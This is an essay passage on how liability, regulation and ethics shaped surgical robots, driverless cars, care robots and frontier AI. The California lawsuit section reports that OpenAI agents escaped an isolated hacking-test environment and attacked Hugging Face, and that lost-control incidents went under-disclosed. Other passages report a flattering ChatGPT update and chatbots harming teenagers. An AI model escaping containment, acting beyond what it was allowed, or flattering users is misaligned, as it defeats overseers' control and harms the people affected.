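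Research has gone further. In July 2025 a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot trained partly on videos of surgeons had carried out the main steps of a gallbladder removal on eight organs from dead pigs, with no one steering it. Living patients breathe and bleed, so the robot was still far from ready for an operating theatre. The FDA finalised guidance in December 2024 that lets makers get planned updates to AI software approved in advance instead of applying for each one.

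A company trying to sell a robot like this in 2026 still would not know how a court would divide the blame between the machine and the surgeon watching it. Its exposure to lawsuits would depend heavily on how the FDA reviewed the robot. If the FDA demanded full premarket approval, the company would face years of trials, but *Riegel* would block most claims about the design. If the FDA cleared the robot as equivalent to an earlier one, the company could start selling much sooner, but injured patients could ask a jury to decide whether the design was good enough.

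## What ethical scrutiny changed: crash dilemmas and care robots

For several years the best-known question about driverless cars was whom they should kill when a crash is unavoidable. In one example, children run into the road, and the car can either hit them or swerve off a cliff with its passenger. A human driver would have no time to think about the choice, but a carmaker can program it years beforehand. Philosophers had argued over similar cases since 1967, when Philippa Foot described a driver who can steer a runaway tram away from five people and towards one.

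If ethicists influenced driverless cars or care robots, the effect should show up in how engineers built the machines, what rules officials wrote, or when the machines went on sale.

### A car that people wanted others to buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015; published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved, and only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one.

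People felt differently about owning such a car. When 259 people imagined riding with a relative or another companion, their median likelihood of buying the self-sacrificing car was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying was 21 with a law that forced cars to minimise deaths and 59 without it.

This is a social dilemma, in which each person gains by doing something that would hurt everyone if all did it. Someone who both drives and walks would be safer in a town where every car minimised deaths, but safest of all if only their own car didn't. Regulation is the usual remedy, but Bonnefon and colleagues warned that it could backfire here, because if it put buyers off, slower adoption might cause more deaths than the rule prevented.

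That was a reasonable worry in 2015, but the surveys asked people who had probably never been in a driverless car to picture one killing them. Many people have since taken driverless taxis without knowing how the software would make such a choice. A taxi passenger also doesn't choose the programming, so most of the buyer's dilemma disappears when companies sell rides instead of cars.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) presented crash dilemmas in an online game. Players chose who would die when a car's brakes failed, and the possible victims included children, doctors, homeless people and dogs. The game collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories, though only 130 countries supplied 100 or more responses, according to MIT News. Players mostly spared humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.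 The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

The Moral Machine's players were volunteers, disproportionately young, male and educated, and a sample of millions doesn't correct for that. They were also told exactly who would die, information a real car wouldn't have. The game made crash dilemmas famous, but no carmaker is known to have used its results to program a car.

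### How the German rules became law

In October 2016 a Mercedes safety manager, Christoph von Hugo, told a car magazine that the company's automated cars would save the people inside them. After an outcry, Mercedes said the magazine had misquoted him. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had first met a few days before the remark. Its 14 members included a former constitutional judge, a Catholic bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, so the industry helped write the rules.

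The commission published 20 rules in June 2017. Under these rules, a car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. In an unavoidable crash, it must not distinguish between people by age, sex or health, which rules out the preference for the young that Moral Machine participants later showed. People who create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

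The commission's members had more trouble deciding whether the number of victims should count. Suppose a million people use the roads, and twelve times a year a car is about to kill three of them but could swerve and kill one other person instead. If the cars never swerve, 36 people die each year, and if they always do, 12 die. As long as nobody knows beforehand which group they will be in, swerving cuts everyone's yearly risk of death from 36 in a million to 12 in a million. The commission accepted that this reasoning could justify programming a car to reduce the number of victims, and compared it to compulsory vaccination. But the argument works only if the risk falls equally for everybody, and people who usually walk alone might do worse than people who walk in groups.

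The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might differ if all of them were already in danger, but admitted that its members hadn't agreed.

In August 2017 the transport ministry said it would implement and enforce the guidelines, according to Engadget's *Germany will implement ethical guidelines for self-driving tech* (2017), and Traffic Technology Today reported that the cabinet had adopted an action plan. This led to a clause in the 2021 law, which permits driverless cars in approved areas. The bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires each car to have an accident-avoidance system that aims to prevent and reduce harm, gives human life the highest priority, and doesn't weigh people by personal characteristics. In its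 notes to the bill, the government credits the commission and cites its seventh rule by number.

The statute leaves out the commission's ban on trading one life against several. In its notes, the government argues that rules for particular dilemmas would always be incomplete. A 2022 decree, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, adds that when the car must endanger either its occupants or other people, it may not put the other people's safety below that of its occupants. This prohibits the priority for occupants that von Hugo seemed to have promised.

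Ethicists changed a rule in Germany, but it's much harder to find a launch that they delayed. A government report to the Bundestag found that, to its knowledge, no company had applied for approval of an automated car under the earlier 2017 law. It gave the state of the technical rules for automated lane keeping as a possible reason and didn't cite ethics.

The commission's less famous rules may matter more. It held that officials should license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Under the 2022 decree, a maker's tests must be able to show that its car is safer than one with a human driver. This requirement can keep a car off the road, whereas the clause on personal characteristics forbids something no maker was known to be planning.

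The commission also tried to reduce the fear of lawsuits. It compared automated driving to an airbag, which sometimes kills someone by inflating when it shouldn't. The death is a wrong, but the maker isn't liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected of it to reduce the risk. That would give carmakers something close to a negligence standard.

### "Slam on the brakes"

Engineers mostly thought the dilemma was a distraction. Andrew Chatham, who worked on Google's cars, told the *Guardian* in 2016 that the answer was almost always "slam on the brakes". Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car that is doing 30 miles an hour and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The car stops just short of the pedestrian if it begins braking after a tenth of a second, but hits them at about 18 miles an hour if it takes half a second. Swerving is less predictable than braking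 in a straight line, and it uses some of the grip the tyres need for braking.

A car can choose between victims only if it can identify them and predict what will happen to each. The software in the Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle and as a bicycle. The commission conceded in 2017 that no system had the information to predict the harm from a crash reliably. The German decree reflects this limit by requiring a driverless car to avoid collisions through emergency braking, or by swerving where that endangers nobody. In ordinary driving, a car that gives way must stay more than three seconds from a calculated impact unless the maker can justify a smaller gap, but there is no comparable number for choosing between people.

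In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) compared the academic literature with the business and technical reports of companies that held Californian testing permits. Crash dilemmas dominated the academic debate. The companies didn't discuss them directly in their reports, though some showed concern about extreme situations. Academics and companies both prioritised safety and cybersecurity. The companies seemed to favour designs that carried the least liability, which meant obeying traffic rules, avoiding collisions and helping investigators afterwards.

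Company reports are a poor guide to what engineers discuss in private, since lawyers would stop a firm from publishing a plan for choosing whom to kill. But the finding suggests that liability shaped this part of the design more than ethics did. A maker can far more easily defend a car that stayed in its lane and braked as hard as it could than one that deliberately turned towards a bystander, even if the turn saved three other people. Fear of a jury would therefore push a firm towards braking even in the rare cases where swerving was better.

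The engineers' reply leaves part of the question open, because cars distribute risk even when they face no dilemma. A car that moves half a metre to the left to give a cyclist more room brings its passenger closer to oncoming lorries. Bonnefon and colleagues raised a harder example, in which a car could avoid a motorcycle by hitting a wall, since its passenger is more likely to survive than the rider is. Over millions of trips, the settings that govern these choices affect who gets hurt. A regulator could examine those settings with crash data, which would be more useful than another survey about trolley problems.

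### The objections to care robots

The commission mentioned care robots only briefly. It accepted a robot that lays out a patient's medicine but objected to one that forces the patient to take it. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, had discussed this problem and several others in their 2012 paper *Granny and the robots*.

Their first concern was that care robots could reduce human contact. A care worker who feeds or washes someone also talks to them, and for a lonely person this may be the only conversation of the day. They also worried that people lifted and moved by machines might feel like objects, especially if they couldn't control the machines.

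Cameras that let a daughter check whether her father has fallen also let her see him undress, and someone with dementia may forget that the cameras are there. Robots could also come to restrain people gradually. Few people would mind a robot that turned off a forgotten cooker, but the same concern for safety might justify one that blocked the front door.

The Sharkeys objected that companion robots can deceive people. Someone who believes that a robot pet loves them is mistaken about something important, and relatives who encourage the belief may be treating that person like a child. But the Sharkeys didn't reject care robots altogether. A machine that helps someone reach the toilet alone can give back some privacy and independence, and the Sharkeys wanted designers and carers to weigh such gains against the losses.

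### What the safety standard requires

The international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, came out in 2014. It covers mobile servant robots, machines that support a person's body, and machines that carry people. It excludes medical devices, toys and anything faster than 20 km/h.

Under the standard, a maker first lists the ways the robot could hurt someone and estimates how likely and how severe each injury is. The maker then removes as much of the danger as it can through design, for example with weaker motors or rounded edges. To reduce the remaining danger, it adds protections such as sensors that stop the robot near a person. It may rely on warnings and instructions only after taking these steps. The list of hazards must include wrong decisions by the robot's software, and the maker must test that its precautions work.

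The standard gives engineers a process to follow but often no threshold for when a robot is safe enough. In 2014, for example, there was too little agreed data to set general limits on how hard a robot may press against a person. A maker that follows the standard can still expect to defend its choice of limit in court. In the European Union, though, following the standard creates a presumption that the robot meets the machinery law, which removes a good deal of doubt about whether it may be sold.

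Most of the Sharkeys' objections fall outside the standard. A robot seal could pass every test and still leave its owner with fewer visitors. The British standards body tried to fill this gap in 2016 with BS 8611, which treats deception and loss of privacy as hazards for designers to assess. BS 8611 is guidance, so a maker can ignore it without losing the right to sell its robots.

Some designs do respond to the privacy objection. King Tsushin Kogyo, a Japanese company, developed a bedside sensor that shows staff only a resident's outline, so they can check whether the resident is getting up without having to watch them on video. The company also had a commercial reason, because care homes and families are more likely to accept such a sensor.

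### Japan removed most of the legal obstacles

Japan tried harder than any other country to get robots into nursing homes. Officials believed that companies were holding back partly because there was no agreed way to test a machine that touches frail people. In 2009 the government started a project to develop such tests, and the following year a safety centre opened in Tsukuba with equipment for checking stability, collisions and electrical faults. The work contributed to the safety standard ISO 13482. In February 2014, Panasonic's Resyone, a bed with one half that turns into a wheelchair, received the first certificate under the finished standard.

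Special zones were the second part of the policy. From 2003, Fukuoka let developers test walking robots on public streets, which traffic law would normally have prohibited. Kanagawa's zone, set up in 2013, also put makers in touch with care homes willing to try prototypes. The street permits did little for care robots, which work indoors, but the homes gave makers a realistic place to test them.

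The third part was money. According to the anthropologist James Wright, the national government had spent more than $300 million on developing care robots by 2018. It also set aside ¥5.2 billion in the 2015 budget year to help homes buy them, and prefectures had their own subsidies. From April 2018, a home with sensors for at least 15% of its residents could earn a bonus for extra night staff by adding 0.9 of a worker instead of one. This rewarded homes, on a very small scale, for replacing human presence with machines, which is what the Sharkeys had feared.

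### The same machine under different laws

The law classed care robots more by their makers' stated purpose than by their mechanics. Paro is a robot seal that moves and cries when someone strokes it. HAL, made by the Japanese company Cyberdyne, is a powered leg frame that detects faint electrical signals on the skin when the wearer tries to move. Cyberdyne sold closely related versions for everyday support and for medical treatment.

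| Device | Place and year | How the law treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Paro | Japan, 2005 | Consumer product |
| Paro | United States, 2009 | Medical device of moderate risk |
| HAL | Japan, 2008 | Non-medical equipment for rent |
| HAL | European Union, 2013 | Medical device |
| HAL | Japan, 2015 | Medical device for certain rare nerve and muscle diseases |
| HAL | United States, 2017 | Medical device for people with spinal cord injuries |

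Cyberdyne obtained approval for medical use of HAL in Europe 27 months before it did in Japan, and it opened a treatment centre in Bochum, where German accident insurers paid for some patients. This resembles ROBODOC's move to Germany, but the consequences were milder because HAL doesn't involve surgery and the non-medical version was already available in Japan. The Japanese delay mainly postponed insurance cover for patients. It also produced some evidence, since approval there rested on a small randomised trial in which patients walked about 10% further in two minutes after training with HAL.

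Denmark dealt with Paro's ethical problems through training. The Danish Technological Institute, which distributed the robot seal, had care workers take a course before using it, so that they would treat it as an aid to their work with residents and not as a babysitter. This is probably the clearest case of ethical concern changing how people used a care robot, though the robot stayed the same.

### Why the robots ended up in cupboards

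Japan had a safety standard, testing centres and subsidies for care robots, but Wright cites a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions in which only about 10% had introduced any. This suggests that legal doubt was not the main obstacle to adoption.

Wright spent 18 months in Japan and watched one nursing home try three machines. Hug, a lifting robot, lasted only a few days. Staff found it tiresome to push from room to room, it suited few residents, and it took time they would have spent with people. Pepper, a small humanoid, led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements to get residents to join in.

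Residents and staff liked Paro better. But one woman kept trying to pull off its fur, and another became so attached that she wouldn't eat or go to bed without it. Staff had to supervise the use of the seal as well as look after the residents, so Paro, like the other two machines, added work for the people it was supposed to relieve.

A larger trial raises similar doubts about the value of Paro, which costs around $6,000. In 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a study of 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some residents got a working Paro, some got one with its robotic functions switched off, making it in effect a soft toy, and the rest got their usual care. The working seal improved mood and reduced agitation compared with usual care, but its only advantage over the switched-off seal was that residents engaged with it more.

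In a 2021 working paper on 860 Japanese nursing homes, the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka reported more encouraging results for other machines. Well-run homes may both buy robots and keep their staff, so simply comparing homes with and without robots would mislead. The economists instead used differences between prefectures' subsidies, which affected whether a home bought robots but were not obviously connected to how well it was run. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses, mostly on flexible contracts, and had less difficulty keeping staff.

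In a later paper, the same economists found that homes with robots used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure sores. This is a correlation, but it goes against the Sharkeys' fear about restraint. A sensor that alerts staff when a confused resident is getting up may remove a reason for tying him to the bed. Workers also moved towards tasks that need a human touch, although the Sharkeys had expected contact to decline.

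These findings fit with Wright's better than they seem to. The economists' strongest results were for monitoring devices, which sit by the bed and need little attention, while the machines Wright saw fail were ones that staff had to move or supervise. Cost clearly mattered, because subsidies led more homes to buy robots, and Japanese homes without robots cited cost most often as the reason. But subsidies couldn't make Hug useful enough to justify the effort of pushing it down the corridor.

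Some managers worried that a robot might malfunction and hurt someone, so liability may have discouraged purchases. It can't have been the main reason, since homes bought many bedside sensors under the same law but not the lifting machines. Ethics seems to have mattered mostly through the staff. The workers who gave up on Hug shared the Sharkeys' first objection, that a machine can take time away from people, though they may not have known the paper.

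### Humanoids at home and the price of insuring them

Home humanoids raise several of these problems at once. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for household chores, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first American deliveries planned for 2026. For jobs that NEO couldn't do alone, a 1X employee could see through its cameras and control it remotely. Owners could approve each session, blur the people in the picture and put rooms off limits. So before delivering the robot, 1X had designed for the Sharkeys' worry about privacy, though buyers still have to trust a stranger who can see inside their homes.

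The safety standard suits these machines less well. A wheeled robot is usually safest when it stops, but a humanoid that loses power while standing falls over, possibly onto the person it was helping. In 2025 an international working group was drafting a standard for robots that have to keep their balance, starting with factories, where employers can train people to stay clear, which isn't possible with toddlers or visiting grandparents in a home. If someone is injured during a remote session, there may also be a dispute over whether the operator or the software was at fault. In such disputes over cars, operators have often taken the blame.

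By late 2026 some insurers were willing to set premiums for robots. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire planned to start selling cover for AI robots in November. The policy covers repairs, other people's claims for injury or damage, and the cost of replacement workers or a rented robot while the insured one is out of service. Premiums are about 20% higher than for conventional industrial cover. In China, CPIC insures humanoid robots by the day, week or month.

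Insurance for cars has developed further. Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about half as much per mile while Full Self-Driving is on, which suggests it expects fewer or cheaper claims, although the driver is still responsible. Allianz Partners will insure Waymo's fleet and its product liability in London and Munich. According to PYMNTS, 38 US states require autonomous vehicles to carry minimum liability cover, ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California.

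A 20% surcharge suggests that insurers don't consider liability for robots unmanageable. If ordinary cover for a machine costs $5,000 a year, cover for a robot costs about $6,000, and a factory can easily compare the extra $1,000 with the wages it saves. Marchant and Lindor's fear that operators would be unable to get insurance looks exaggerated for this kind of robot. But factories are much more predictable than homes, and because the price covers breakdowns as well as injuries, it doesn't show how much the insurer expects to pay victims.

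Insurers also have few claims to learn from, so they may misprice the first policies. Selling cover by the day limits that risk for CPIC, which can raise its price or stop selling soon after a bad accident. If it stopped, a family that had bought a humanoid to look after a parent would be left with an uninsured robot.

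## How far the lessons carry over to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the firms that build them. These firms have needed almost no prior approval. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, but the reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

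American developers' legal uncertainty is mostly about liability. Courts have barely begun to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the chatbot's design was defective.

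### What OpenAI changed after people sued

Adam Raine killed himself in April 2025 at 16, and that August his parents sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT had told him. The company announced parental controls a week later and released them before the end of September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had meanwhile spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and thought the company was working urgently on changes, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that were unsatisfactory by its own criteria in conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence.

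On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its suit has ten counts and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable (Tech Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*, 2026). Eleven weeks later, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The company automatically assigns users to this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). It adds safeguards on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content, and limits conversations that could lead a teenager to see the chatbot as a person or companion (Maxwell, *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ Amid Lawsuits, Protests*, 2026).

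Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The limit on companionship closely fits that complaint, but these suits can't have caused it because it came two months earlier. OpenAI responded to the suits mainly by pointing to protections it already had.

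Florida's suit could have prompted the teen version, though OpenAI says it builds on parental controls, age estimation and other work that began before Florida sued. The company also faced private suits, and students had protested across the country the week before the launch. By October, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The settlement is more than 70 times the Miami verdict against Tesla.

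OpenAI redesigned ChatGPT quickly, while the Raines' suit was still pending. Makers of medical devices tended to hold back new products until a lawsuit ended, perhaps because a redesign could look like an admission. OpenAI changes ChatGPT every few weeks anyway, so one more change would look little like an admission. The redesign is better evidence for the argument that legal uncertainty makes products safer than anything in Tesla's history, although nobody has measured whether fewer people came to harm.

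Character.AI went further and gave up some customers. In November 2025 it stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, after several families had sued it and while federal regulators were asking questions.

### Features that Europe got late

Several companies have kept AI products out of the European Union for a time, or released them there later than in the United States.

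| Product | American launch | EU launch | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | The Irish data protection regulator said it lacked information about the product |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Meta blamed Europe's "complex regulatory system" |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that interpret images | September 2024 | Licence excluded people and firms based in the EU | Meta had called European regulation "unpredictable" |
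| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple cited "regulatory uncertainties" under a competition law, the Digital Markets Act |

In most driverless-car delays, the technology may not have been ready. Here the products were already on sale elsewhere, so these companies come closer than most carmakers to passing Smith's test for developers that blame the law. Apple's case allows a comparison, because the competition law covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. Mac owners in the EU could use Apple Intelligence in English from October 2024. Most Europeans would have waited for part of the iPhone delay anyway, because Apple didn't add French, German, Italian or Spanish until the following spring.

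Meta's case is better evidence about uncertainty. Meta said it was unsure whether EU privacy law allowed it to train models on Europeans' data. Britain had kept almost the same law after leaving the EU, but British officials applied it more clearly. Meta found the British regulator easier to predict and planned to release the model there. But Meta was also lobbying the EU at the time, so it had a reason to make the rules look burdensome.

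None of the three companies blamed its delay on the threat of injury lawsuits. The delays came from privacy and competition law, and in Google's case from a regulator whose questions worked rather like a requirement for prior approval. Italy's privacy regulator went further in March 2023 and ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later with two modest improvements, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

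Relocation by AI companies has mostly remained a threat. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI law, but withdrew the remark within days.

### What California's suit will test

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment for testing their hacking ability. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

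California is suing on grounds of unfair competition and public nuisance rather than negligence, but the court will probably still have to consider what a careful developer would have done. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Villasenor makes the same kind of argument about the carmaker that tested its brakes only on dry roads. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). If that is true, OpenAI will find it difficult to argue that the July attack was a complete surprise.

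OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Common practice helps a defendant, but it isn't a complete defence. In 1932 the owner of two tugs lost a case over barges that sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, and few other tugs had them. Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could say the same about isolating AI agents from the internet, or it could find that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably.

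The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both, the total would be $400,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. A court order to change how it tests models or to give up profits would matter far more. The suit is too new to have changed anything, and the safeguards OpenAI added after July predate it.

### Where the comparison with machines holds

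The comparison with frontier AI is weaker for relocation, at least for products already on sale. Uber had to put its cars on lorries to escape California's rules, but an AI company can serve a model to Arizona or Germany from the same building, so it gains little by moving. A user injured at home can usually sue at home, whereas the German ROBODOC patients who turned to California did not succeed with their claims there. To avoid a country's liability rules, a company has to stop serving people there, as Meta and Apple did for other reasons. However, a developer can still do training and internal testing wherever the law allows, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

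The parallel is also weaker because a new AI release reaches far more people at once. Waymo added one district at a time and had about 4,000 cars in late 2026. OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and estimated that 0.15% of them, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a new version mishandled one in a thousand of those conversations, it would fail about 1,200 people in its first week, long before any of their cases could reach a court. But fixes can reach users just as quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it three days later. Waymo's software recalls are the nearest equivalent.

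It is often hard to prove that a chatbot caused harm, which weakens the comparison with cars and strengthens the one with surgical robots. A family suing over a death has to show that the person would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently. The conversation usually survives as a written record, though, so the family has more evidence than ROBODOC's patients had. Causation is even harder to prove when a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, because the criminal chose to do it, might have found the information elsewhere, and may have used several companies' models.

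The worst harms that frontier AI could cause have no precedent in robotics. A drone or a car can kill a handful of people, and an insurer can cover that. If someone used a model to help start a pandemic, the damage could exceed the value of every AI company combined, so the objection that firms can't lose more than they have applies even to the largest of them. This difference weakens the parallel more than any other. Insurers seem nervous about much smaller harms too. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, while others were beginning to sell cover for humanoid robots.

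Frontier AI also has no equivalent of crashes per mile. Even if California is right about the 80 incidents, outsiders can't tell whether they occurred in closer to 1,000 test runs, which would be alarming, or ten million, which would be much less so. Developers also disagree about what counts as an incident. In this respect, they are unlike Waymo but fairly similar to Cruise and Tesla, neither of which published enough for outsiders to calculate a comparable rate.

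Finally, rivals release new models every few months, while the lawsuits over medical devices typically lasted seven years. A frontier developer that waited that long to launch would go out of business. The device studies are therefore a poor guide to how much liability would delay frontier AI, and developers will probably fear falling behind more than they fear a verdict. Courts will often judge products that have already been withdrawn. The Raines sued over GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT less than six months later.

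### Charging developers for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, which would make developers strictly liable. Because nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, Weil would add punitive damages to smaller cases in which a similar failure could have been catastrophic, even if the developer had not acted maliciously or recklessly. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

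Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer will never pay it. If the flaw also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident that leads to a lawsuit, $10 billion in punitive damages for that accident would make the developer account for the full $100 million beforehand.

The idea deals directly with harms a firm can't pay for, which ordinary liability leaves out. It also doesn't require a court to know which precautions were reasonable, something Shavell thought courts would judge badly for cars. The July attack was roughly the sort of event Weil had in mind, since models that had escaped control did limited damage to a company that could sue.

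Weil's rule would make liability much heavier and, at first, much less predictable, because the award would depend on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The right award would be $100 billion if the jury put that chance at 1 in 1,000, but $1 billion if it put it at 1 in 100,000. Expert estimates differ by far more than this factor of 100. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so an accident that did $5 million of harm would normally support less than $50 million in punitive damages.

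Another problem with Weil's proposal is that a developer facing $10 billion for a near miss would have a strong reason not to mention it. Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its account to officials when far less money was at stake. The proposal also relies on a victim who can sue, and there was none when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

### What American law already demands

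In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for RAND, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues concluded that developers already face substantial liability if their models cause serious harm, especially if they neglect the industry's leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing before release and safeguards against misuse. It is much less certain how far a developer is liable for what other people do with its model, and the answer may differ between states.

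On this view, a developer can reduce its liability risk by matching the most careful firm in the industry, and whenever that firm improves, the standard rises for the rest. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore recommend that companies and industry bodies develop and publicise better safety procedures. This would be cheap and require no new law.

Legal uncertainty also gives firms a reason to be wary of publishing a demanding test first, because lawyers can then use that test against any company that didn't run it, or against the company that published it if it later skips a step. Fear of lawsuits hasn't silenced frontier developers so far. They publish long reports on the dangers of their own models, much as Waymo publishes its safety case.

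### Protection for firms that meet a standard

Another group of proposals would shield a developer from some lawsuits if it met a certified standard. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let private bodies, overseen by the state, certify AI developers and given certified firms a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The bill stalled in committee. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, supported this approach because he preferred that expert bodies, rather than juries, set AI safety rules. Certification would be voluntary, and firms that declined it would still face ordinary suits.

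Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, in which an innovator hurries to reach a known standard that ends its liability, supports part of this case. The ruling that shielded devices with full FDA approval also seems to have stopped lawsuits from holding back new devices. But the FDA usually has clinical trials to examine in such reviews. ROBODOC had a certificate from a respected German testing organisation, but patients could not tell from it whether the robot was better than a surgeon.

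The bigger problem for frontier AI is that nobody knows what the standard should be. A UN regulation could require a car to give ten seconds' warning because engineers can measure ten seconds. No agreed measurement shows that a model won't deceive its operators or help somebody build a weapon, and a test that works on this year's models may be useless on next year's. If developers also choose and pay their certifiers, the strictest certifier may have no customers. A certificate that was easy to get would remove the incentive lawsuits give developers to make their models safer, and put little in its place.

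### Europe's two directives

The new EU product liability directive, which covers software and applies from 9 December 2026, lets victims claim for medically recognised psychological harm and loss of personal data as well as physical injury. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. When the maker is outside the EU, such as a developer serving its model from California, the victim can still generally claim from its importer or representative.

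These rules deal well with tracing harm. Under similar rules, ROBODOC's patients might have got further than they did in Frankfurt. Companies also know that one directive covers the whole EU, but they still don't know what "excessively difficult" will mean or how safe a court will expect a chatbot to be. Industry groups objected that the presumptions could make companies pay for harm they didn't cause. Businesses can't use the directive, so it wouldn't help a European equivalent of Hugging Face. It also exempts free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

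The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI liability directive, in 2022. It would have helped people who sued under national rules on fault, for example by letting courts presume that a developer's breach of duty had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Many companies had thought it unnecessary alongside the product directive and the EU's AI Act. Axel Voss, the German member steering it through the European Parliament, argued that dropping it would leave legal uncertainty. He was right that claims outside the product directive, such as those for discrimination, still depend on 27 sets of national rules. But Europe's documented delays all had other causes, so it is hard to say that this gap has slowed anyone down.

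If a developer withholds a model from Europe in 2027 and blames the product directive, we will have much better evidence than we do now that fear of injury claims delays frontier AI.

### Bills that would override state law

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call reported that it would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage.

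Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. A year of violations could cost the smallest company covered almost three quarters of its revenue, but the largest might lose only a very small share.

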